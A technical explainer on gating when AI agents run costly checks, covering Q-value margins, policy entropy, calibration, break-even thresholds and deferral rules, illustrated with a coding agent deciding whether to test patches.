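# When an AI agent should pay to check its own decisions: policy entropy and Q-value margins as confidence signals

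## The decision to check, and the signals available for it

Selective checking, also called selective verification, means letting an automated agent carry out most of its decisions directly and checking the rest before they take effect. For example, when a coding agent writes a patch for a reported bug, it can merge the patch into the codebase immediately or run the project's full test suite first. Suppose running the suite costs 5, in a unit that covers computing, waiting and money, and merging a wrong patch costs 100. If the agent tests every patch, it spends 5 each time, mostly on patches that were fine. If it never tests, it loses 100 for every wrong patch. It would do better to test only the patches that are likely to be wrong, but it has to identify them before running the tests.

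The prices here are only illustrative, but the situation is common. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how language-model agents repair software by inspecting the code, proposing a patch, running tests and revising. In 7,745 public records of such agents, they ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task, ranging from about 2 to about 19 depending on the pairing of agent and model. A comprehensive test suite can take from several minutes to hours to run. The language model then has to read the logs, which adds to the cost, and somebody has to maintain a working environment for every repository.

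### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. The *state* is the situation in which the agent has to choose. Here it consists of the repository, the bug report, and the commands the agent has run so far with their outputs. An *action* is something the agent can do next. If it has drafted three patches, its actions are to merge A, B or C. The *policy* is the learned rule that gives each action a probability in the current state, for instance 0.80 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.05 for C.

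Sutton and Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, write the policy as $\pi(a \mid s)$ and define the value of an action under it as

$$q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1} \,\middle|\, S_t = s, A_t = a\right],$$

where the $R$ terms are the rewards still to come and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the later ones. In words, this is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards. An agent rarely has the true figure. It has a learned estimate, the *Q-value* $Q(s,a)$, and the estimate can be badly off. With the patches the arithmetic is easy, because a merge ends the task. If a right merge earns 0 and a wrong one −100, the Q-value of a merge is −100 times the estimated probability that the patch is wrong. Let the three Q-values be −10 for A, −30 for B and −80 for C.

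A *check* is any procedure that uses extra resources to test the proposed action, or replace it, before it takes effect. A test suite, for example, tests the action. In *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026), a planner searches ahead, and its plan replaces the action of a fast neural network. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a human or machine expert can take control of the agent. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026), coding agents generate alternative actions, and a small model picks the best.

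Designers can partly control how much work a check takes. *PerfAgent* (2026) describes a code-optimisation agent that uses coverage data (records of which tests exercise which code) to run only the tests that a change affects. This cut the number of tests by 47% to 99% on two benchmarks.

Checks can also be wrong. A *harmful flip* occurs when a check turns a correct decision into a wrong one, as when a test fails at random and the agent discards a good patch. Perhaps more often, a check misses an error. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, 81% to 100% of the commercial agents' patches that failed the official evaluation had passed the agents' own tests, depending on the setting.

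The *gate* is the rule that decides, in each state, whether to run the check. Zou and colleagues write it as a variable $g_t$ that equals 1 when the agent checks at step $t$ and 0 when it does not. The action the agent finally executes is then

$$a_t^{\star} = \begin{cases} \arg\max_{a \in A_t} v(h_t, a) & \text{if } g_t = 1,\\ a_t & \text{if } g_t = 0,\end{cases}$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to that step, $a_t$ the policy's own proposal, $A_t$ the set of candidate actions and $v$ the score that the verifier gives each of them. The average of $g_t$ over a task is the rate of checking. A gate that checks 4% of steps should at least do better than a rule that checks a random 4%, and a test of that kind, with the number of checks held equal, is a *matched-call comparison*.

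Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, study gates that can reject an answer outright, as well as accept it or send it for the expensive check. An agent with such a gate could discard a hopeless patch without spending 5 to check it.

### What the gate can use before the agent pays

By the time the agent has a patch to propose, it already has several useful numbers. These include the policy's action probabilities and, if the agent learned them, its action values. If its designers trained an *ensemble*, meaning several networks that learned the same task separately, the agent also has each network's answer, and measuring the spread of those answers takes little computation.

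Labiosa and Hanna use only gate inputs that can be computed without search, because the advantage of their fast policy is that it needs no planning time. Their gate receives an uncertainty score from an ensemble, the distance to the goal, the gate's previous choice, and a short history of all three. They leave out the raw state because a gate that learned from raw states would be unreliable in the same unfamiliar places as the policy. Danesh and colleagues, by contrast, let their gate use the state, along with the internal workings of the agent that might need help, but nothing from the expert.

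The result of the check would be the most informative input, but the gate cannot use it because the agent must spend the 5 to get it. It is easy to get this wrong in a study. A researcher who has run the suite on every patch in a dataset already has all the results. If an input to the gate comes from those runs, such as the number of failing tests or the length of the log, the gate will look excellent on that dataset, but the input will not be available in use. Kiyani and colleagues note that a verdict exists in principle for every answer, but the system observes it only when it calls the costly verifier. An agent that merges a patch untested therefore does not learn what the suite would have shown. The designer can still freely use the results of earlier checks to train or adjust the gate.

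Some signals cost something, but less than the full check. Zou and colleagues use a small model, with 4 billion parameters, to score the coding agent's proposed action. The agent generates alternatives only when the score falls below a threshold. Their cost formula has a separate term for scoring. The patch agent might likewise spend 0.1 on a quick review by a small model before deciding whether to spend 5 on the full check.

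### Q-value margin and policy entropy

The *Q-value margin* is the estimated value of the best action minus that of the second best:

$$m(s) = Q(s, a_{(1)}) - Q(s, a_{(2)}),$$

with the actions in descending order of Q-value. For the three patches it is −10 − (−30) = 20. Theorists call the same difference the action gap. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) points out a limit of it: the gap measures what the agent loses by departing from the best action just once, and so it does not measure the difference in value between two whole policies. It also comes in units of reward. If a designer doubles every reward, every margin doubles, and the agent is no surer of anything than it was.

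Two other quantities are easy to confuse with the Q-value margin. The first is the best Q-value minus the worst, which is 70 for the patches. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, use this difference to measure how important a state is, reasoning that the agent's choice doesn't matter if all actions have the same value. With two good patches and one disastrous one, this difference is large while the margin is close to zero. The second is the gap between the two highest action probabilities, here 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. Danesh and colleagues call this gap the margin, as does duo-ai's software documentation, *Logit Algorithms*. It measures how strongly the policy prefers its first choice and contains no estimate of reward.

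*Policy entropy* measures how spread out the action probabilities are:

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln \pi(a \mid s).$$

The three patches contribute 0.18, 0.28 and 0.15, for a total entropy of 0.61. Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely. The maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10, for three actions and grows with the number of actions, so 0.61 would be a smaller share of the maximum with thirty patches. Programmers often reverse the sign so that a higher number means more confidence, as duo-ai does. Its agent asks for help when the score drops below a threshold.

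Q-value margin and policy entropy can indicate different levels of confidence. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value has zero policy entropy in every state, even when its two best actions have almost the same Q-value.

Entropy is also used to measure disagreement in an ensemble of networks. For continuous actions, such as steering a robot, Labiosa and Hanna compute the variance of the networks' outputs in each dimension of the action and sum the variances. For discrete actions, they average the probabilities from the $M$ networks, $\bar{P} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i p_i$, and compute the entropy of the average. This entropy combines disagreement between the networks with each network's own uncertainty. If two networks both give patches A and B an even chance, the average is 0.5 for each patch and the entropy is 0.69. The average and the entropy are the same if one network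 is certain of A and the other is certain of B, although the networks disagree only in the second case.

### Where uncertainty comes from, and what makes a signal good

*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data or training, so more learning could remove it, whereas *aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance in the environment and would remain. Suppose the bug is in a programming language that hardly appeared in the agent's training. The agent's estimates then rest on very few examples, and practice in that language would improve them. This is also a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations an agent meets in use and those it met in training. Now suppose the patch changes how long a program waits for an outside server before giving up. Whether the release works on its first day depends partly on how busy the server is, which the agent cannot learn to predict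 through practice. The test suite may well catch a mistake in the unfamiliar language, but it cannot reduce the uncertainty about how busy the server will be.

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) use a similar pair of terms in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of models that can decline to answer. In novelty rejection, the model declines because an input is too unlike its training data. In ambiguity rejection, it declines because it cannot recover the right relation between input and answer in that region. Ambiguity is broader than aleatoric uncertainty, because it covers both real chance and the errors of a model too simple for its task, such as a straight line fitted to a curved boundary. They add that apparent chance may just be missing information. For example, an agent may be unable to choose between two readings of a bug report, but could find out which is right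 by asking the person who wrote it. A gate's designer therefore has to ask whether the available check supplies what the agent lacks, and labeling the uncertainty "epistemic" or "aleatoric" does not fully answer that.

The two remaining terms describe the quality of a signal. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches observed success. If a signal is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the decisions it gives 80% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is how well a signal ranks wrong decisions below right ones, whatever its scale. Suppose that 80 of every 100 patches are right. A signal that gives every patch a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which patches to test. Kiyani and colleagues use a constant score like this as their example of a calibrated but uninformative verifier. A signal that gives every right patch 0.52 and every wrong patch 0.51 is badly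 calibrated, but a threshold between the two values would separate every wrong patch from every right one.

Which property matters more depends on the decision. If the agent has exactly ten test runs per hundred patches, it needs only a good ranking. If it has to weigh the price of 5 against the loss that a test would probably prevent, it needs a probability. Neither a margin of 20 nor an entropy of 0.61 is a probability, so someone first has to convert such scores into success rates, using decisions whose outcomes are known. They can then measure calibration by comparing the predicted rates with the actual ones on new decisions.

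### From the reject option to agents that call verifiers

Similar ideas appeared earlier in pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described an optimum rule for a system that can refuse to classify an input, and Hellman studied the same option that year. A model with a *reject option* returns either a prediction or a refusal, after which a human expert might take the case. Hendrickx and colleagues classify such models by how the rejector relates to the predictor, and their categories fit gates well. A separated rejector uses only the input, as a detector of unfamiliar repositories would. A dependent rejector uses the predictor's output, as a gate based on margin or entropy does. An integrated design uses a single model that has refusal as one of its possible outputs.

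A second line of work started from the value of information, the principle that an observation is worth as much as it improves the decision that follows. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) cites Howard's 1966 work for this principle. In *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and related work, Russell and Wefald applied it to an agent's own thinking. They treated each computation as an action and valued it by the expected improvement in the eventual decision, minus a penalty for computing. In 2012, Hay and colleagues restated the problem as a decision process in which the actions are computing and stopping. *Learning to select computations* (2017) states that the agent should stop computing and act when no further computation has positive value. A classifier usually hands off an input it rejects, whereas here the agent uses what it has learned from its computations and may run more.

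Reinforcement learning researchers have studied this question using a learner and a teacher. Clouse (1996), in *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, combined learning from reward with learning from an expert. According to Torrey and Taylor, he approximated the learner's confidence by the difference between its best and worst Q-values. In Chernova and Veloso's *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (2009), an agent asks for a demonstration when it is unsure what to do. In Torrey and Taylor's 2013 work, the teacher decides when to give advice. It can do so only a fixed number of times, and it computes the best-minus-worst difference from its own fully learned Q-values. In *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the student decides. It estimates its epistemic uncertainty and then asks the teacher, uses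 a model of the teacher's earlier advice, or follows its own policy, and it can ask only a limited number of questions. In the setting Danesh and colleagues studied in 2025, the learner can hand control to an expert and later take it back, but it never interacts with the expert during training.

Language-model agents usually check their decisions by calling a verifier. Kiyani and colleagues published their rules for accepting, rejecting or checking a model's answers in February 2026. Three works from October 2026 use different kinds of gate to decide when to check. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) uses the value of information to decide whether an agent should verify a stored memory before acting on it. *LocalAgent* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to decide when to call its verifier. Zou and colleagues open the gate when a learned score crosses a threshold,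 and the model that produces the score also ranks the alternatives.

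## Working out what a check is worth

The value of a check is the loss it prevents, minus the loss it causes and the cost of running it. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's proposed action is right, $L$ the loss if it is wrong, and $c$ the cost of running the check. The check corrects a wrong action with probability $d$ and turns a right one wrong (a harmful flip) with probability $f$.

An agent that acts directly loses $(1-p)L$ on average. An agent that checks pays $c$ every time, still loses $(1-p)(1-d)L$ to errors the check fails to repair, and loses another $pfL$ to harmful flips. Checking is cheaper when

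$$c + (1-p)(1-d)L + pfL < (1-p)L.$$

Subtracting $(1-p)(1-d)L$ from both sides leaves $c + pfL < (1-p)dL$. In words, the price of the check plus the damage it does must be less than the loss it repairs. Solving for $p$ gives the break-even rule:

$$p < \frac{dL - c}{(d+f)L}.$$

For the patches, $L$ is 100 and $c$ is 5. A perfect test suite has $d = 1$ and $f = 0$, so the threshold is 95/100, or 0.95. If the suite leads to a repair for only 80% of wrong patches and spoils 2% of right ones, the threshold falls to 75/82, or about 0.915. Patch A has a Q-value of −10, which implies a 0.90 chance of being right. This is below both thresholds, so the agent should test it with either suite. Merging A untested has an expected loss of 10. Testing it with the imperfect suite reduces that to 8.8, made up of 5 for the run, 2 for wrong patches left unrepaired and 1.8 for right ones spoiled. The imperfect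 suite therefore saves 1.2, while a perfect one would save 5.

As $L$ grows, the cost of the check matters less and the threshold rises toward $d/(d+f)$, which is 0.976 for the imperfect suite. If a patch is 98% likely to be right, the agent should merge it untested, however large the loss from a wrong merge, because this suite would spoil more good patches than it would repair bad ones. If the check costs more than $dL$ (80 here), it isn't worth running at any confidence level.

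The agent needs to know $p$ only well enough to land on the correct side of the threshold. If it estimates 0.70 and the truth is 0.85, it tests the patch either way, so the error doesn't affect its decision. If it estimated 0.93 for the same patch, it would skip a test worth running. In *Bellman Language Models*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) found that a language model's estimates were accurate enough in a simulated coding task with known probabilities. When a standard solver used those estimates to choose actions, its decisions were as good as those from the true probabilities and better than the model's own choices.

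### Repair and damage rates in practice

A repair chance of 0.8 is optimistic for many agents, because the check has to find the error and the agent then has to fix it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured both steps for ten agents that work through a command line. The researchers replayed each run up to the agent's first complete solution, scored that solution with the official evaluator, and compared the score with what the agent's own checks had found. The checks detected 61.43% of wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49.36% of the errors they detected. Multiplying the two gives a $d$ of about 0.30.

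The agents' checks passed 90.25% of the correct solutions. Even if the agents had broken all the others, $f$ would be about 0.10. At the patch prices, the threshold falls from 0.84 to 0.63 as $f$ rises from 0 to 0.10, so an agent with checks like these should run them much less readily than one with a near-perfect suite.

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) derive the same break-even point for a free check in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, with the letters $d$ and $f$ swapped. They split each answer to a financial question into the facts it must state correctly, then measured how many missing facts a revision recovered and how many correct ones it damaged. When a model reviewed and revised its own draft, it recovered 8.1% and damaged 6.7%, so revision adds more correct facts than it removes only if the draft has fewer than about 55% of the required facts right. Their system looks for a specific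 suspected error and limits what the model may edit. On the drafts it sent for repair, it recovered 20.3% and damaged 5.3%, which raises the break-even point to about 79%. Part of that improvement may come from the choice of drafts rather than the repair.

Both rates also depend on the task. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) had a small language model answer questions and then check every answer, with instructions to change it only if a check failed. We can work out $d$ and $f$ from their accuracy figures and counts of harmful flips. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 59.0% to 75.5% even though checking changed 2.2% of all answers from right to wrong, so it must have corrected 18.7% of all answers. Dividing that by the 41.0% that were wrong at the start gives a $d$ of 0.46, and dividing 2.2% by the 59.0% that were right gives an $f$ of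 0.04.

| Benchmark | Right before the check | Right after it | $d$ | $f$ | Break-even $p$ for a free check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 59.0% | 75.5% | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.4% | 93.4% | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 76.5% | 72.3% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.49 |

On CommonsenseQA, the check was about as likely to change a right answer as to correct a wrong one. At those rates, it could have helped only a model that was right less than half the time, and this model was right on three-quarters of the questions.

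In the GSM8K row, checking has no average benefit because its gains on unfinished attempts are offset by its losses on finished ones. In 38 of the 1,319 attempts, the model ran out of room before it finished, and checking raised accuracy on those from 15.8% to 52.6%. On the 1,281 finished attempts, it lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%. A gate that detects whether an attempt finished could therefore improve accuracy by checking only the unfinished ones.

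### Accepting, rejecting or checking

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best rule has two thresholds when the agent can also reject its proposal without a check. For each answer, their gate receives a score $w$ between 0 and 1 that takes fewer resources to produce than the check does. An answer counts as correct if the check accepts it, so the check makes no errors in this model.

Take the price of one check as the unit of cost. Let $a$ be the penalty for accepting a wrong answer and $b$ the penalty for rejecting a right one. If $w$ is the true chance that the answer is right, the expected costs are

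$$\text{check: } 1, \qquad \text{accept: } a(1-w), \qquad \text{reject: } bw.$$

The proof rests on the fact that a rule's total cost is an average over the scores it meets. To minimize the average, the agent only has to pick the cheapest action at each score, and choosing at random among the three can never do better. On a graph against $w$, the cost of checking is a flat line, the cost of accepting falls to zero at $w = 1$, and the cost of rejecting rises from zero at $w = 0$. Checking is at least as cheap as rejecting when $1 \le bw$, and at least as cheap as accepting when $1 \le a(1-w)$. The thresholds are therefore

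$$t_{\text{low}} = \frac{1}{b}, \qquad t_{\text{high}} = 1 - \frac{1}{a}.$$

The agent rejects below $t_{\text{low}}$, accepts above $t_{\text{high}}$ and checks in between.

A wrong merge costs 100, or 20 test runs, so $a = 20$ and the upper threshold is 0.95, as before. Suppose discarding a good patch costs 20, because a programmer has to write the fix again. Then $b = 4$ and the lower threshold is 0.25. Patch C has a 0.20 chance of being right. Measured in test runs, the expected cost is 16 for merging it and 0.8 for discarding it, compared with 1 for testing it, so the agent should discard it without a test. For patch A, at 0.90, the expected cost is 2 for merging and 3.6 for discarding, so the agent should run the test.

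If $t_{\text{low}}$ is above $t_{\text{high}}$, there is no middle region and the agent should never check. It needs only one cutoff, the probability at which accepting and rejecting have the same expected cost. For the patches, that cutoff is 5/6, or about 0.833. Merging or discarding a patch with that chance of being right costs 16.7 on average, so a test run that costs more than 16.7 is never worthwhile.

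The theorem assumes a calibrated score because the formulas treat $w$ as a probability. Suppose the agent gives a group of patches a score of 0.97 when only 85% of them are right. It merges them untested, expecting an average loss equivalent to 0.6 test runs per patch, but the actual average is 3. Testing each patch would have taken one run. Kiyani and colleagues also give an online algorithm that adjusts both thresholds as verdicts arrive and does not require calibrated scores.

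They also show how much a calibrated score can save. The lowest achievable cost is

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\{1,\; a(1-W),\; bW\}\right],$$

where $W$ is the score of a randomly drawn answer. If every patch gets the same calibrated score of 0.8, the minimum is 1 each time, so the agent tests everything, pays 5 per patch and saves nothing by having the score. Now suppose the score is 0.98 for 80% of the patches and 0.08 for the rest, again with perfect calibration. The average is still 0.8, but the agent merges the high group, discards the low group and tests nothing. Its expected cost is 0.384 test runs, or 1.92 per patch. Kiyani and colleagues call this property *sharpness*: a sharp score is often close to 0 or 1.

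Real test suites sometimes give wrong results, which narrows the range in which checking is worthwhile. Pauker and Kassirer worked out a well-known version of this calculation for medicine. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains their two thresholds for an imperfect diagnostic test. A doctor should rule the disease out without testing if its probability is below the lower threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one.

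The same method works for the patches. Suppose the suite catches 80% of wrong patches and fails 2% of right ones, and the agent discards every patch that fails. Testing then costs $5 + 20(1-p) + 0.4p$, merging costs $100(1-p)$ and discarding costs $20p$. Testing is cheapest when $p$ is between about 0.63 and 0.93, compared with 0.25 and 0.95 for a perfect suite. The lower limit moves more because a fifth of the wrong patches now pass. Patch B, at 0.70, is still worth testing, but a patch at 0.50 no longer is.

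### When the checker has the same trouble as the agent

A fixed threshold on $p$ works if $d$ and $f$ are the same for every decision. The two groups of GSM8K attempts show that they can differ a great deal. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out the best rule for the general case. They studied cascades, in which a cheap classifier answers first and a *deferral rule* decides whether to call a more expensive one, whose answer then replaces the first. If an error costs 1 and a call costs $c$, the agent should defer on input $x$ exactly when

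$$\Pr(\text{second model right} \mid x) - \Pr(\text{first model right} \mid x) > c.$$

This is another form of the break-even rule, except that $d$ and $f$ can now change from one input to the next. After a check, the decision is right with probability $p(1-f) + (1-p)d$. The check therefore raises the probability of a right decision by $(1-p)d - pf$, and it is worth making when this increase exceeds $c/L$.

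Suppose the agent can check a patch by calling a stronger model that writes its own version. On a bug in a common programming language, the agent has a 0.70 chance of being right and the stronger model has a 0.95 chance. The call costs 5 and saves 25 on average. On a bug in an obscure language, the chances are 0.40 and 0.42, so the same call saves only 2. A gate that uses only the agent's confidence would send the second bug to the stronger model before the first, and would lose 3 on average on that call.

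Jitkrittum and colleagues also state that confidence alone gives the best possible trade-off between accuracy and calls if ranking inputs by the first model's chance of being right produces the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the second model. The two orders match when the second model is equally reliable on every input, for example because it is always right. They also match when $d$ and $f$ are constant, since the gain from checking then falls steadily as $p$ rises.

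They tested three situations in which the condition fails, all in image classification:

- **A specialist checker.** The first model knew all the classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The second had trained on every dog picture but only a small fraction of the others. Deferral by confidence sent it difficult pictures of other things, on which it did worse than the first model.
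- **Noisy labels.** The researchers gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 classes out of 100. Both models then did badly on those classes, so the extra calls achieved nothing. Their low confidence resembles aleatoric uncertainty, in that a larger model trained on the same data could not remove it.
- **Distribution shift.** Some classes had 500 training images and others only 50, while the test set had equal numbers of each. The larger model coped better with the rare classes, but the first model's confidence did not reveal where this advantage lay.

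In all three, a rule that accounted for the second model's likely errors gave better accuracy for the same number of calls over at least part of the range. To estimate the second model's advantage without calling it, Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small network to predict that advantage from the first model's output probabilities.

Confidence is still a useful signal. When both models had trained on the full range of clean, balanced data, the learned rules brought little or no improvement. The small network could also overfit. In one test, where the second model's strengths were harder to predict, the network did well on its training data but failed to generalize. For most designers, it makes sense to start with confidence and look for groups of decisions where the checker is also weak.

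### When no result would change the action

Even an accurate check has no value if its result can't change the decision. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* explains that a further test is useful only if its result could move the probability of disease across the threshold for treatment. If a patient is so likely to have tuberculosis that the doctor would treat even after a negative result, there is no need to test.

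The patch with even odds is a similar case. The agent is as uncertain as it can be about whether the patch is right, yet running the imperfect suite would be worth nothing, even if the run were free. The agent should merge a patch only if its chance of being right is above 0.833. A pass raises the chance from 0.50 to 0.831 and a failure lowers it to about 0.02, so the agent should discard the patch either way.

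*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* works out the range of stakes within which a check can have value. Its main example is an agent about to ship something to an address it stored sixty days ago, with a recorded confidence of 0.72. Let $q$ be the chance that the address is wrong, $\theta$ the loss from shipping to a wrong address, and $\kappa$ the cost of declining to ship. A check gives the right answer with probability $r$, which is above one half. By Bayes' rule, the chance of error after a confirming result is

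$$q^{+} = \frac{q(1-r)}{(1-q)r + q(1-r)},$$

and after a refuting result it is

$$q^{-} = \frac{qr}{(1-q)(1-r) + qr}.$$

If $\theta q^{-} \le \kappa$, the agent should ship even after a refutation. If $\theta q^{+} \ge \kappa$, it should decline even after a confirmation. The check can therefore have value only when

$$\frac{\kappa}{q^{-}} < \theta < \frac{\kappa}{q^{+}}.$$

This example takes the recorded confidence at face value, so the chance of error is $q = 0.28$, and assumes that declining costs 10 and the check is right 90% of the time. A confirmation lowers the chance of error to 0.041, and a refutation raises it to 0.778. The check can therefore change the decision only if the loss from an error is between about 13 and 241. If the check costs 1, it is worth running only when that loss is between about 17 and 206.

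For routine documents, with a loss of 10, the agent should ship without checking, at an expected loss of 2.8. For an item with a loss of 100, the expected loss is 28 if the agent ships unchecked, 10 if it declines, and 7.04 if it checks first, so it should check. With a loss of 300, even a confirmed address leaves an expected loss of 12.4, which is more than the 10 for declining, so the agent should decline without checking. The stored address and the confidence are the same in all three cases, so a threshold on confidence alone could not produce these decisions.

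The upper limit exists because the check is imperfect. A perfect check would lower the chance of error to zero, so the agent should use it at any higher stake, provided it costs less than $(1-q)\kappa$, which is 7.2 here.

The whole benefit of a check comes from the cases in which the agent sees a bad result and does something else. The paper identifies a tempting mistake, which is to value a check by how much it reduces the expected loss of the planned action. On average, a check doesn't reduce that loss at all. For the item with a loss of 100, the expected loss is 28 before the check. Afterwards it is 4.1 with probability 0.676 or 77.8 with probability 0.324, which still averages 28.

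To test the effect of stakes, the researchers varied the size of the loss while keeping the action and the stored evidence the same, with 500 simulated cases at each of three levels. Their gate checked in 0%, 15.8% and 62.8% of cases as the loss rose. At the highest level it let no harmful actions through, while a version that ignored the size of the loss let them through in 64.2% of cases. At the middle level the two versions performed identically, both letting harmful actions through in 64.2% of cases. A gate of this kind lets errors through when, by its estimates, the loss is too small to justify catching them, so it is only as good as those estimates.

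Evaluating checks one at a time can also undervalue checks that work together. Suppose the agent should ship only after confirming both the address and the recipient's phone number. Confirming just one would not change its decision, so each check appears worthless. The gate therefore looks two checks ahead when no single check appears worthwhile. In development tests in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools, the agent then carried out 100% of safe actions, up from 17.0%, and still no harmful ones. The average cost of checking rose from 0.059 to 1.213.

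Language models deciding for themselves often buy checks that cannot help. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models scenarios with known probabilities and costs, so the best choice could be calculated exactly. In one group, the model could pay to test either of two collaborators before deciding whether to replace one. In the scenarios where testing was a mistake, the models bought 108 tests, 61 of which could not have reduced later costs. In another case, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that lowered the expected loss by 0.046.

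Greater uncertainty does not necessarily make a check more valuable either. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) considers an agent that knows something has disrupted its plan but not how badly. Measuring the damage is worthwhile only if the agent thinks it could fall on either side of the threshold where the best revision to the plan changes. If the agent's beliefs spread further into the range where its default choice is already right, it becomes less certain about the damage, but measuring the damage becomes less valuable. This happened in 375 of 400 instances in which the range of possible damage cut off the agent's beliefs on one side.

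## Using the gap between action values as a confidence signal

The break-even rule needs the probability that the agent's proposed action is right, but many agents have Q-values instead. The easiest signal to compute from these is the Q-value margin, the best value minus the second best. A wider margin suggests a clearer choice, but how reliable it is depends on how large the errors in the Q-values are compared with the margin.

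### When a margin guarantees the right choice

Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the true value of action $a$ in state $s$ if the agent acts optimally afterwards, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the agent's estimate. The *greedy* action is the one with the highest estimate. *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) shows that, with two actions, the greedy action is the best one if both estimates are off by less than half the gap between the actions' true values. *A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proves the same for any number of actions.

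The proof takes one line. Let $a^*$ be the truly best action, $b$ any other action, and $g$ the true gap between the best action and the second best. If every estimate is off by less than $g/2$, then

$$Q(s,b) < Q^*(s,b) + \frac{g}{2} \le Q^*(s,a^*) - \frac{g}{2} < Q(s,a^*).$$

The first and last steps use the error bound. The middle step holds because the true value of $b$ is at least $g$ below that of $a^*$. Every other action therefore gets a lower estimate than $a^*$, so the agent picks $a^*$.

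The agent can't see $g$, but a similar argument works with the margin $m$, which it can see. If no estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$ and $m$ is greater than $2\varepsilon$, the greedy action is the best one, because it stays ahead even if its estimate is $\varepsilon$ too high and the runner-up's is $\varepsilon$ too low. The margin between the patches is 20, so A is better than B as long as each value is off by less than 10, meaning that each patch's estimated chance of being right is off by less than ten percentage points. With larger errors, the choice is no longer guaranteed to be right, but it may still be, because errors in the same direction cancel.

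The guarantee covers only the choice among the listed actions. Suppose the three patches had chances of 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05 of being right. The margin would be 30, wider than before, but the best patch would still probably be wrong.

Farahmand used the half-gap result to explain why agents often perform almost perfectly while their Q-values are still far off. In a chain of 500 states with a discount factor of 0.95, he improved the estimates step by step. Over $k$ steps, the largest error shrank roughly as $0.95^k$, while the reward lost through wrong choices shrank faster, roughly as $0.95^{1.85k}$. At those rates, 50 steps reduce the error by a factor of 13 and the loss by a factor of about 115.

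The loss shrinks faster for two reasons. If no estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$, a wrong choice is possible only where the true gap is at most $2\varepsilon$, so it costs at most $2\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ falls, fewer states have gaps that small. Farahmand describes how rare they are with the condition

$$\Pr(0 < g \le t) \le c_g\, t^{\zeta},$$

where $c_g$ and $\zeta$ are constants of the task. The average loss per choice is then at most $2\varepsilon \cdot c_g(2\varepsilon)^{\zeta}$, which is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1+\zeta}$. With $\zeta = 1$, halving the error cuts this bound to a quarter. With $\zeta = 0$, which places no restriction on the task, it only halves the bound. His full theorem multiplies the bound by a further constant, because a wrong choice can also lead the agent into states it would not otherwise visit.

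### Why some rules ask at small gaps and others at large ones

The gap therefore affects both how likely the agent is to choose the wrong action and how much value it loses by doing so. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (Farahmand, Precup and colleagues, 2014) describes this trade-off. A larger gap makes errors in the estimates less likely to reverse the order of the actions, but increases the loss when they do. The method trains a classifier to copy the greedy choices, weighting each mistake by the gap in that state. Farahmand and colleagues warn that weighting all mistakes equally can produce a surprisingly bad policy.

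A gate that always checks the smallest margins has the same problem. It may catch many wrong choices that each reduce the return by 0.1 and miss one that reduces it by 50.

Published rules differ on whether a small or a large gap should trigger intervention. In *Effective Human-in-the-loop Control Handover via Confidence-Aware Autonomy*, Crockett, Ruvane and colleagues tested a rule that hands control of a robot to a human when the margin is small. Torrey and Taylor's teacher uses a rule called *importance advising*, under which it gives advice when the difference between its best and worst action values is large.

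These rules are compatible because they use different agents' Q-values for different purposes. The robot's own estimates are noisy, so when the margin is small, noise may have put the wrong action first. A competent teacher's estimates are fairly accurate, so a large gap means that a student could lose a lot by choosing badly. In the video game Pong, for example, a wrong move hardly matters while the ball is far away, but it can lose the point when the ball is about to reach the paddle.

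The value of advice depends on both the gap and the chance that the student errs, but each rule uses only one of them. Suppose a state has two actions whose true values differ by $G$, and the student picks the wrong one with probability $q$. Correct advice then saves $qG$ on average. If the gap is 10 and the student errs 1% of the time, advice saves 0.1. If the gap is 1 and the student errs 40% of the time, it saves 0.4. Importance advising would favor the first state, although advice is worth four times as much in the second.

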